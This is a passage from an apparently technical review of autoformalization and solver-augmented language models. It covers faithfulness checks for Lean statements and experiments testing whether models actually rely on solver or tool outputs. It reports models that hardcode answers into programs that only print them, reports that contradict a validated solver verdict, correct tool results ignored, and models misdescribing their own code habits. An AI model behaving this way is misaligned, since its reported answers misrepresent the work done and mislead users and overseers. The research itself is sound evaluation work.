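The premise now forces $t$ to be 22, which is even. With 10 in the slot, the theorem claims that "$t$ is odd" and "$t$ is 10" are either both true or both false. Both are false, so Lean accepts the proof. It accepts 11 for the same reason, and this second acceptance exposes the error. The statement is also provable with 17, the correct answer, so a pipeline that tried only 17 could have reported a verified solution.

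Lin and colleagues used 626 problems from the MATH-500, AMC and AIME collections. The 1.8% flagged with GPT-5.6 Sol as the formalizer is 11 of these problems. Among the open-weight formalizers, the rate was 4.5% for Goedel, 5.2% for StepFun and 6.5% for Kimina. Results were much worse on harder problems. For AIME 2025, Lean accepted at least one answer for 20.3% of the open formalizers' statements and two different answers for 12.2%, so more than half of the statements with an accepted proof were wrong.

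An unfaithful statement does not always lead to a wrong final answer. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol's statements, only 0.7% to 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were incorrect, depending on the prover.

Lin and colleagues showed 225 flagged statements to two language model judges, which agreed that 187 (83.1%) were unfaithful. If each problem really has only one answer, the pairs of proofs had already established that all 225 were unfaithful, so the figure is more useful as a measure of the judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 37 of the unfaithful statements, including 17 that GPT-6 Astra also passed. Lin and colleagues reprint 15 flagged statements that models had considered faithful. In at least eight of them, the conditions can't all be true together, so Lean would accept any number as the answer.

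The chairs puzzle shows the kind of error the test misses. If a formalizer drops the clue about Cy and Bob, three seatings fit, so the test can flag the statement. But if it reads "left of" as "right of" in both clues, the only seating that fits is Bob, Cy, Ann. That seating is wrong, but the test misses the mistake because there is no second answer.

The test also depends on a prover that can find the second proof. Lin and colleagues trained their prover with twice the usual reward for a proof that works for two answers. In one comparison, their 1.7-billion-parameter model flagged 2.7% of statements, while Leanstral 1.5, a 119-billion-parameter prover without this training, flagged 1.9%.

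### Translating back into English

In back-translation, a language model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the question, and another model compares the translation with the original question. If a program contains `bob < cy` by mistake, the translation should read "Bob sits left of Cy", which contradicts the clue in the question.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use this method to build a Lean library from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards agency NIST. They don't show the first model the comments in the Lean code, since a comment such as "Cy sits left of Bob" would reveal the intended meaning. They keep the two roles separate because a single agent may notice a mismatch and ignore it.

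An automatic check based on back-translation can greatly overestimate how many problems a model has translated faithfully. In their miniF2F audit, Ospanov and colleagues reviewed translations by the Herald model, which had up to 128 attempts at each problem. The automatic judge found a faithful translation for 97.5% of the test problems, but human reviewers found one for only 62.7%. For Kimina's formalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

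With a single attempt per problem, a language model judge was stricter than humans, passing 58.6% of Kimina's translations while humans passed 88.1%. The number of attempts probably explains the reversal. With 128 attempts, a judge that occasionally passes a bad translation has 128 chances to do so, and the pipeline keeps whatever passes. Repeated sampling against a fallible judge therefore has much the same effect as training against a flawed reward.

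### Testing the formula and the proof

Mei and Douglas add two computational checks. One, the numerical check, converts the Lean statement into a program, picks points from the stated domain and compares the two sides of the formula. A wrong sign shows up at almost any point. The check can miss an isolated exception, and it can't handle definitions, limits or most infinite sums. It also passes a statement that covers too small a domain, because the formula is still true at every point the program tries.

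This check tests whether a statement is true, which isn't the same as whether it matches the source. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' collection concerns any function $f$ that is differentiable (in the complex sense) around the closed unit disk, with $f(0) \neq 0$. Let $T_m(z)$ be the Taylor series of $f$ around 0, cut off after the term in $z^m$. The statement claims that some constant $C$ satisfies

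$$\left|1-\frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right| \le C\,|z|^{m+1}$$

for every $m$ and every $z$ in the disk. For $f(z) = e^z$ and $m = 1$, $T_1(z)$ is $1 + z$ and the left side is $|z|$, so $C$ would have to be at least $1/|z|$. No constant is large enough as $z$ approaches 0. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false claim, and only the numerical check flagged it. A person then has to work out whether the source or the translation is at fault.

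The vacuity check looks for statements that are vacuously provable. It first tries a few trivial proof methods. If a full proof exists, it also replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict one another. Kimina's theorem about $3^x = 5$ has this defect.

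In Mei and Douglas's library, this check caught an error that every language model judge had missed. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by their real parts. Some zeros have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so a complete list in that order can't have a first entry. No list could therefore satisfy the premises, and Lean accepted a proof derived from the contradiction.

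Mei and Douglas ran the checks on three outside collections. Experts then reviewed the flagged statements that the collections treated as correct, and any flag they rejected counted as a false alarm.

| Check | Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements (351) | ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics (367) | RLM25, research mathematics (621) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment and back-translation | 151 flags, 25 false alarms | 203 flags, 17 false alarms | 367 flags, 143 false alarms |
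| Numerical | 76 flags, 0 false alarms | 85 flags, 0 false alarms | 12 flags, 4 false alarms |
| Vacuity | 23 flags, 10 false alarms | 4 flags, 3 false alarms | 12 flags, 8 false alarms |

The numerical check was the most reliable of the three but covered few of the research statements. The first two collections contain no proofs, so testing on them could not show the full value of the vacuity check.

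The combined checks let fewer errors through than GPT-5.5 did as a single judge. On the textbook statements, 1.9% of those the combined checks accepted were wrong, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.5. The figures were 9.2% and 14.8% on ProofNet, and 4.8% and 15.7% on Mei and Douglas's own test set. But the combined checks also flagged more of the statements labelled correct. On the textbook set, they flagged 38.4% of these, compared with 11.4% for GPT-5.5.

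These comparisons have weaknesses. GPT-5.2's grades serve as the labels for the textbook statements. Of the 289 wrong statements in Mei and Douglas's own set, 76 were errors that the numerical or vacuity check had originally found, which favours their method. The numerical check also isn't fully mechanical, since it made an average of 2.6 paid model calls per statement.

### Why a second model's approval is weak evidence

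Language model judges can work well. On a sample of translations from an outside system, Zhang and colleagues' pair of judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, and the humans confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the pair accepted. But requiring the second judge's approval made little difference, because Gemini passed 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 passed. Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between the models isn't independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

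The judge will probably miss more of the formalizer's errors when both models come from the same family. Such models share much of their training, so they are more likely to misread an ambiguous clue in the same way. The judge then compares the formal statement with its own misreading and finds that they match.

Suppose that one translation in ten is wrong and that a judge passes all the good ones. If it also passes one in ten of the bad ones, about 1% of the translations it passes are wrong. If it tends to miss the same errors as the formalizer and passes six in ten of the bad ones, the figure is about 6%, which isn't much better than the 10% with no judge.

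This argument doesn't depend on the judge favouring models from its own family, and Zhang and colleagues' results show no sign of such favouritism. GPT-5.2 judged every system's translations, including its own, at least as strictly as Gemini did.

An older judge can also reject correct translations from a newer formalizer. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that compiled, and a later review by stronger models found real errors in only four of them. As formalizers improve, a growing share of a fixed judge's rejections will be wrong.

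A model can also correctly judge that a formal statement is unfaithful but miss some of its defects. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had eight models match each part of an English statement to the corresponding Lean code and mark the defects. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Fixing every defect a model lists may therefore leave others in place.

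Judges also fill in missing context without mentioning it. In one textbook, a theorem about a vector space applies to both real and complex numbers, but only an earlier page makes this clear. A Lean version restricted to complex numbers looks correct to a reader who hasn't seen that page. Feng and colleagues removed the context from 85 such statements so that the remaining text had more than one possible reading. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of them as undecidable. For 52 of the 85, it had judged both readings correctly when they were stated explicitly, yet it gave a definite verdict in every run without the context.

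The audit in *Fyan* (2026) extracts the parts of the original and its translation and compares them one by one. It costs about 0.15 yuan per statement, against 0.007 for a direct judgment, and raised 39 false alarms on 150 good translations. That may be acceptable for a long document, where a missed error spreads to later statements and a false alarm only triggers another round of repair.

### What each method can find

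| Method | What it compares | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered steps | Whether the formal versions of a correct step and a wrong one are provable | Translators that repair mistakes or make them provable | Changes of meaning that don't affect whether a step is true |
| Two answers | Proofs for different answers to a single-answer problem | Missing conditions and impossible premises | Wrong statements with only one provable answer |
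| Back-translation | An English version of the formal statement with the question | Reversed, missing or added conditions | Subtle contradictions, and anything the models misread |
| Numerical check | Two sides of a formula at sampled points | Wrong signs, constants and functions, and false sources | Domains that are too small, and statements it can't compute |
| Vacuity check | Whether a proof still works without its conclusion | Impossible premises and trivial statements | Wrong statements with consistent premises and a real proof |
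| Direct judgment by a model | The formal statement with the question | In principle, any mismatch | Shared misreadings, further defects and missing context |

If a question is about all real numbers but its formal statement covers only positive ones, the statement can be true and still pass both the numerical check and the vacuity check. To find the error, a person or a model has to read the question and the formal statement side by side. Checking depends even more on this comparison outside mathematics. A legal question usually has no formula to evaluate and no numerical answer to replace, so the vacuity check is the only mechanical check on a single translation that carries over easily.

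## Testing whether the answer depends on the solver's result

Even when a formal statement matches the question and the solver answers it correctly, the model can report an answer that it reached by other means. To test for this, researchers have to make an intervention, a change to one part of the pipeline, and see whether the model's answer changes too. The crudest intervention removes the solver, and the most precise one replaces a single result that the solver returns.

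### Taking the solver away

In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared accuracy with and without a solver. In one condition, the model reasoned in prose and picked an answer. In the other, it translated the problem into first-order logic, and a fixed program passed the translation to Z3, Prolog or a constraint library. The model had one attempt at the translation, and if it didn't run, the system picked an answer at random. The table gives accuracy in percent on two standard benchmarks.

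| Model | ProofWriter, prose | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, prose | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.6 |

On a third benchmark, PrOntoQA, every score was 100%. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the solver changed accuracy by −0.25 to +0.63 percentage points, depending on the model. In 2023, Logic-LM reported gains of about 12 points for GPT-4 on the two benchmarks in the table, but it also let the model revise its translations.

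The newer models did rely on the solver, even though using it hardly changed their accuracy. Whenever a translation ran, the solver's result was the final answer, because the model had no chance to overrule it. GPT-5's two scores on ProofWriter imply that it was right both with and without the solver on at least 97% of the problems, so the solver could add little.

Harder problems are more informative. On machine-made puzzles that take one to five steps of deduction, the two methods did about equally well. The solver's lead was 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. The true lead may be larger, because Wang, Seggoju and Paschke discarded any puzzle on which a language model's answer to the text disagreed with the solver's. That filter removes faulty translations, but probably also some puzzles that models get wrong when they reason in prose.

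Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 were prompted to write logical formulas but kept solving the problems in ordinary language, so the solver received almost nothing it could run. This failure could be detected without a test.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove reliance either. Guo and colleagues compared image agents with and without tools, and point out that counts of correct answers can't distinguish a tool that helped from one that happened to be used when the answer was correct.

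### Editing what the model wrote

A more precise test leaves the pipeline in place and edits an intermediate output. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a filled-in checklist, and then a decision. A fixed rule derives the correct decision from the structure, so each edit has exactly one correct consequence.

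| Dataset | Structure the model writes | Decision | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True or false for each item in a chemistry marking scheme | The student's score | Flip some items |
| AVeriTeC | Yes or no to sub-questions about a claim | Verdict on the claim | Flip some answers |
| TabFact | A query over a table | Whether the table supports a statement | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | The values of a Python function's variables, step by step | The function's output | Change one value |

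Call the model's structure in case $i$ $\hat m_i$, its decision $\hat y_i$, and the fixed rule $C$. The first measure, $F_{\text{ID}}$, is the share of cases in which the model's decision follows from its own structure:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i\right]$$

The researchers then put the edited structure $m_i^\star$ in the prompt and ask for a new decision $\hat y_i^\star$. The second measure, $F_{\text{Strong}}$, counts a case only if the decision was consistent both before and after the edit:

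$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^\star)=\hat y_i^\star\right]$$

Suppose a model marks ten chemistry answers, and in eight of them its score equals the total of the items it ticked, so $F_{\text{ID}}$ is 0.8. A researcher then flips one item in each marking scheme and asks again. The model gives the new total in five of those eight cases and repeats its old score in the other three, so $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is 0.5. The gap of 0.3 is the share of all ten cases in which the score matched the items before the edit but not after it.

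Somov and colleagues ran the test on 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The average gap was about 18 percentage points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and 7 on TabFact. A small gap can be a bad sign. Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on TabFact only because its decisions never followed from its queries.

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest gap. Its $F_{\text{ID}}$ on CRUXEval was 0.74 and its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ was 0.16, so nearly four in five of its consistent answers stopped being consistent after the edit. The function's source code was still in the prompt, and a model that is good at reading code can work out the output without the trace. Similarly, a model that can solve a three-person seating puzzle on its own can answer without using Z3's result.

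In a further experiment, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass their structures to a tool that applied the rule exactly, and took the tool's output as the decision. Most gaps fell below 0.03. On AVeriTeC, where they had been as high as 0.63, none was above 0.03. Two small models still had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18 on RiceChem, apparently because they had trouble writing the marking scheme as a valid tool call.

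In this experiment, models that wouldn't follow an edited structure in their own text did copy it into a tool call, and a pipeline that reports the tool's output then passes the edit through to the answer. But the experiment always took the tool's output as the answer, so no model could read the result and disregard it. It therefore can't show what happens in systems where the model writes the reply.

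Somov and colleagues also conclude that much of the original gap was computational, meaning the models had trouble applying the rule themselves. The experiment can't establish this, because when a tool performs the last step, the models also can't bypass the structure. Somov and colleagues favour the bypass explanation for CRUXEval.

### Replacing what the tool returned

Whether a call is decorative depends on what the model would have answered had the call returned something else, so the direct test is to change what the call returns. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* with image agents, which can crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering a question about it. Unlike a logic solver, a cropping tool proves nothing, but the agent still requests a result, reads it and writes its own answer, as a model does when it calls Z3 through a tool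 interface.

They made three interventions:

- The policy-level intervention compares the agent with the same model answering directly, without tools.
- The trajectory-level intervention replaces every crop during a run with a random crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. The agent sees the wrong crops and can react to them.
- The step-level intervention replaces one crop, keeps everything before it fixed, and measures how the probabilities of the possible answers change.

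The table shows results for the first two on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details. The last column gives the share of runs with random crops in which the agent used all its allowed tool calls.

| Agent | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
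| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did about equally well with real crops, random crops and no crops. Mini-o3 lost 64 points when the crops were random. With real crops, the two agents scored less than five points apart, so it was hard to tell from their ordinary scores that Mini-o3 relied on the crops much more.

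An accuracy comparison can also make a model seem to rely on a tool's output when it doesn't. On another benchmark, HR-Bench-8K, Thyme's accuracy rose from 68.2% without tools to 73.0% with them, which looks like a modest benefit from the crops. But it scored 74.1% with random crops, so the gain didn't come from the content of the images the tool returned.

For the step-level test, let $g$ be the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. Let $g_{i-1}$ be its value before call $i$, $g_i^{\text{real}}$ its value after the real crop, and $g_i^{\text{cf}}$ its value after a random crop ("cf" for counterfactual). The Visual Evidence Gain of the call is

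$$\text{VEG}_i = \left(g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}\right) - \left(g_i^{\text{cf}} - g_{i-1}\right)$$

The value before the call cancels, leaving $g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{cf}}$. If $g$ is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.6 after a random one, the call seems to have raised $g$ by 0.5. A random crop would have raised it by 0.4, so the real crop's content contributed only 0.1.

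DeepEyes was close to this pattern. On average, $g$ rose by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, a gain of 0.05. Most of the increase in the agent's confidence came from making a call at all.

Mini-o3's average gain was only 0.06, even though its accuracy fell by 64 points. The average is low because Mini-o3 makes many calls and most contribute little. The best call in each run had an average gain of 0.19, compared with 0.05 for DeepEyes. Accuracy also fell because Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested, requested another, and ran out of calls before answering. When Wang, Peng and colleagues made the agents answer at the call limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

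They also found many calls that came too late to matter. For Qwen3-VL-8B, $g$ was already above 0.95 before 64% of the calls. A random crop has almost no effect at that point, but this doesn't quite make the call decorative. An irrelevant result tests whether the model needed the information, but testing whether the call could have changed the model's answer requires a result that contradicts that answer, which a random crop rarely does.

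Comparing a real result with a missing one is an older idea. In 2023, Schick and colleagues at Meta used it to build training data for Toolformer, a language model that learned to call tools such as a calculator. They inserted calls into ordinary text and kept a call only if the call and its result made the following words easier to predict than either no call or the call without its result. This filter selected examples in which the result was useful, but it didn't test whether the trained model used results in its answers.

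### The nearest tests on solvers and provers

Nobody appears to have published an audit in which researchers replace the verdict of a logic solver or proof assistant and count how often the reported answer changes, though two studies from 2026 come close.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) starts from formulas that a solver has proved unsatisfiable, with proofs validated by a separate checker, so the correct report is "unsatisfiable". When nothing forced the models to report the validated verdict, a Llama model contradicted it 62% of the time and a Qwen model 23% of the time. In one pattern, the model correctly states that the solver returned "unsat" but then tells the user that the formula is satisfiable. DeepSeek-R1 tried to rederive the result through its own reasoning and ran out of time.

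The disagreement rates come from a setting that put pressure on the models, so they aren't estimates for ordinary use. The study shows that a correct and proven verdict can fail to determine the answer. Because the verdict stayed the same throughout, the rates don't measure how often a different verdict would have changed what the models reported.

The other study, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), tests whether the content of Lean's error messages helps a model repair failed proofs. A model usually receives these messages before trying again, but it may succeed just because it gets another attempt. The experiment therefore replaces the messages with ones from other problems, in some cases matched for type and length. The paper also reviews two earlier studies by Iscan (2026) that used similar placebos. One found that the content of the feedback helped with repairs but did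 not show that repair beat a fresh attempt, while the other found no confirmed benefit from the content.

Swapping error messages tests whether a model uses Lean's output while looking for a proof, but not whether its final answer to the user reflects that output. In the Tokyo medals problem, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" even though Lean had accepted its proof.

### The tests on three chairs

Suppose a model has worked out the answer Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3 in its trace, then written the correct Z3 program and called Z3. Removing Z3 would not show whether the model had relied on its result, because the model would give the same correct answer without it.

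We can learn more by editing the program. If we change `cy < bob` to `bob < ann`, the only seating that fits is Bob 1, Ann 2, Cy 3. Reversing the clue to `bob < cy` would be a poor edit because two seatings would then fit. A hardcoded program fails this test because its output stays the same. If the output changes and the model reports the new seating, the edit has affected the answer. But the model can see the edited program as well as the result, so it may have solved the new puzzle itself.

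To isolate the result, we keep the question, trace and program as they were and change only what comes back from Z3, from the seating to "unsat". The model then continues from there. One continuation isn't enough, because models don't always repeat themselves. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two runs of the same agent on the same task, with nothing altered, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The tester therefore needs many continuations with the real result as well as with the false one. If $a$ is the seating from the trace, a simple measure is

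$$D = P(\text{model reports } a \mid \text{real result}) - P(\text{model reports } a \mid \text{"unsat"})$$

If the model reports the seating in 98 of 100 continuations with the real result and in 90 of 100 with "unsat", $D$ is 0.08, and in most runs the solver's result didn't affect the answer. If the model reports the seating in only 15 of the "unsat" continuations, $D$ is 0.83, and the result usually did affect the answer. Whoever runs the tool controls what it returns, so this test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

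### Checking a result or ignoring it

A serious objection to reading $D$ as a measure of neglect is that careful checking can also make it low. Given a false "unsat", a careful model could confirm that its seating satisfies the clues and report it, as a user would want. A model that never read the result would report the same seating, so $D$ would be equally low for both.

Models sometimes notice corrupted results, as Mini-o3 did with its crops. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early experiment, gave models a broken calculator that might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5, and they often accepted the wrong numbers. Kraishan tested six models on longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, the agents treated it as a problem in 58.8% of trials. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the corruption raised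 the rate by 32 percentage points. They reacted to explicit error messages in 91.3% of trials.

Asking the agents to check each result didn't change how often they noticed bad ones. Reasoning models noticed bad results less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next step more often, so a changed next step after a bad result isn't a reliable sign that a model has noticed it.

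A tester can adapt the chairs puzzle to separate the two explanations. Removing the clue about Cy and Bob leaves three correct seatings. If the model's trace contains Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3, the tester can return Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3 instead. This seating satisfies every remaining clue, so checking it reveals no error. A model that reports this seating has taken it from the tool. If the model keeps its own seating instead, its answer is also correct, but it can't have rejected the tool's result for being false.

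Cases where the tool is right and the model is wrong are also useful. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, looked for them among models that write Python while solving mathematics problems, using a language model to examine more than 32,000 runs. In 40% to 60% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of model and dataset examined, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool result.

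In one of their examples, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The code returned 17, which is correct, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave that answer without checking it properly. Checking the point (4, −1) would have settled the conflict, since it is on the curve and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17.

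These figures describe open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and cover only failed runs, so they exclude cases where a model was right to overrule its tool. But they do show that models often reject a result without checking it carefully. Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points by telling a model to accept the tool's result if it had written the code with high confidence, and to think again otherwise.

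Somov and colleagues provide further evidence against the charitable reading that models resisted edits because they recognised them as errors. If that were so, models should have followed corrections more readily than corruptions, but in most cases they followed corruptions more readily. The comparison is imperfect because the corrections came from problems that the model had first got wrong, which are probably harder. Somov and colleagues also tried telling the models that the structure might have been edited and took priority over everything else. This helped little, and for Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell from 0.31 to 0.21.

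Models accept a tool's result much more often when they haven't worked out an answer themselves. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, and made the tool return a different value from the one a model was likely to remember. Seventeen of the models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of these tasks. The other two, both older Llama models, ignored it in 11% and 30%, and also called tools for most questions that didn't need one. By a stricter automatic count, the typical rate of ignored results was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures compete with what the tool returns.

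Together with Xu and colleagues' findings, this suggests that a model gives up a remembered fact more easily than an answer it has just derived. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, models are more likely to ignore a solver's result than a correction to a remembered fact, because reasoning models have usually derived an answer before the solver runs, unless the pipeline hides the problem's values from them.

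### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A model may settle on an answer that never appears in its trace. Researchers can look for that answer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to multiple-choice questions while the models are still reasoning. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes often predicted the answer near the start, well before a reader of the trace could have guessed it. On harder science questions, the probes and the reader improved together, which suggests that the models were using the written reasoning to reach their answers. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier set and 33% on the harder one, with little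 or no loss of accuracy.

Models can also decide early whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, using only the models' internal state before the first word of reasoning. The probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether this early signal influences the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues strengthened or weakened it. The strongest adjustments reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, while an unrelated signal of similar strength reversed none.

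The written reasoning often adapted to the change. In one case, the user asked a model to play a song, but its only tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. When the signal was strengthened, it wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action, and made the call.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model needed a tool, as distinct from whether it would call one. Across six models, the probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 on the same scale. A system that used these predictions to decide when to call tools made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7% in accuracy, so many of the original calls had been unnecessary.

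None of these studies involved a solver, but the method would transfer. A probe applied just before the Z3 call could estimate whether the model already encodes a seating, even if its trace contains no solving. The probe couldn't show that the final answer is independent of Z3's result, because the model might still change its answer if Z3 returned "unsat". To show that, the tester has to replace the result. A probe could help the tester choose which runs are worth testing this way.

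### Code that only prints

Some decorative calls can be identified from the log alone, without an experiment. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scheme for describing how agents carry out everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. They derived its 23 categories from 408 recorded runs and applied them to 18 models on 86 new tasks. One category records the role of any code the agent runs. Four of its labels cover code that calculates the result, checks it, produces a file or inspects the computer. The remaining label, "text rendering or placeholder", covers code that "merely prints supplied prose/values or a trivial placeholder". The hardcoded programs described earlier would fit this label.

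The need for such a label suggests that the habit extends beyond constraint puzzles and benchmark mathematics. The label undercounts it, though, because each run gets only one label and any meaningful calculation takes precedence over incidental printing. The labels also describe the code rather than the answer, so a run whose code calculates something is labeled "primary calculation" even if the agent had already decided what to say.

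Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models how they typically behave. The models chose "primary calculation" as the usual role of their code in 83.6% of replies, but code had that role in 56.5% of the recorded runs where they used it.

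## Designs that leave the work to the solver

The tests in the previous section can show that a model didn't rely on its solver, but only after the fact. Designers can also try to prevent this by changing the prompt, the pipeline around the model or the rewards in training, but they have little room to lower accuracy. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) found that in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, models scored lower when they formalized problems than when they solved them directly. A safeguard that widened this gap would give developers a reason to drop the solver.

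### Warning the model

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the prompt, and Amonkar and colleagues tried two. One warns the model against working out the answer in its trace and then writing code that only prints it. The other warns against putting the given numbers into arithmetic before writing any code. Both contrast a bad response with a good one on a word problem about wages, so they contain no hints about scheduling or stacking blocks.

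The average solver-like share of a trace fell from 20% to 14–15%, and accuracy didn't change. Most traces still contained some solving. Nearly all the traces that no longer contained any came from GPT-OSS, while DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed.

The warnings worked much better against hardcoding. GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs for Meeting Planning fell from 40 to none with the first warning and to one with the second. Partly fixed programs, which compute the times but follow an order of visits chosen in the trace, rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Amonkar and colleagues liken this to models that hide a behaviour when training penalises its visible form. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because most of the shortcuts disappeared and independent programs rose from 42 in 100 to 76 with the first warning and 81 with the second. The second warning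 had less effect on BlocksWorld, where GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs fell only from seven to five.

### Five problems in one prompt

Batching is meant to make solving in prose too much work. The model gets five problems of the same kind in one prompt and must write a separate program for each. It can design the encoding once and reuse it, but it would have to work through each problem separately to solve them in prose.

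Solver-like text per problem fell by 62%, but the traces as a whole shrank by 61%, so the solver-like share barely changed. The models wrote less of everything, including the encoding, and still worked out each problem in prose. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 26 points on the logic grids of ZebraLogic.

When GPT-OSS wrote Python for the two scheduling datasets, however, accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher with batches than with single problems, and batches of two, five and ten cut solver-like text by 56%, 78% and 91%. Batching may therefore suit easy, repetitive problems, but it can't help a user who has only one problem.

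### Hiding the values until the program runs

In the third design, the prompt has a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T3` in place of every name, day, time and duration, so the model can't test or rule out the real values. The program receives them only when it runs, in a dictionary called `VALUES`. The dictionary doesn't include who is busy when, so the model still has to write out the problem's structure using the placeholders. Amonkar and colleagues shuffled the placeholder numbers so that `T1` isn't necessarily earlier than `T2`.

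The table compares each design with the standard prompt on the same problems. The designs ran on different sets of problems, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Pairs of runs | Solver-like tokens per problem | Solver-like share of the trace | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2,000 | −23% | −5 points | +1 |
| Second warning | 2,000 | −15% | −6 points | 0 |
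| Five problems per prompt | 1,400 | −62% | −2 points | −5.9 |
| Placeholders | 800 | −97% | −24 points | +2.6 |

With placeholders, the average amount of solver-like text fell from 2,820 tokens to 78, and the share of traces containing any fell from 94% to 15%. The lower figures probably overstate what remained, because when a human checked ten paragraphs that the judge had labelled solver-like in placeholder traces, only four were.

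The gain in accuracy is within the margin of error. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of them the original program had taken something from the trace's answer.

GPT-OSS's traces became 31% shorter, while Qwen's became 54% longer overall and more than three times as long on Calendar Scheduling. In the longest of these, Qwen considered problems that values it couldn't see might cause, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00, even though the prompt specified that every interval ends after it starts and that all times fall within one day.

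### Three chairs with placeholders

To hide the answer in the chairs puzzle, the placeholders have to conceal whom each clue is about. If each person had one placeholder, with Person1 left of Person3 and Person3 left of Person2, the order would still be plain, and a model could write a program that puts `VALUES["Person1"]` in chair 1 without searching. The model instead receives a puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy take chairs 1 to 3, P1 sits left of P2, and P3 sits left of P4, where each placeholder stands for one of the three people.

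```python
from z3 import *

# VALUES is already defined when this program runs
people = ["Ann", "Bob", "Cy"]
chair = {p: Int(p) for p in people}

s = Solver()
for p in people:
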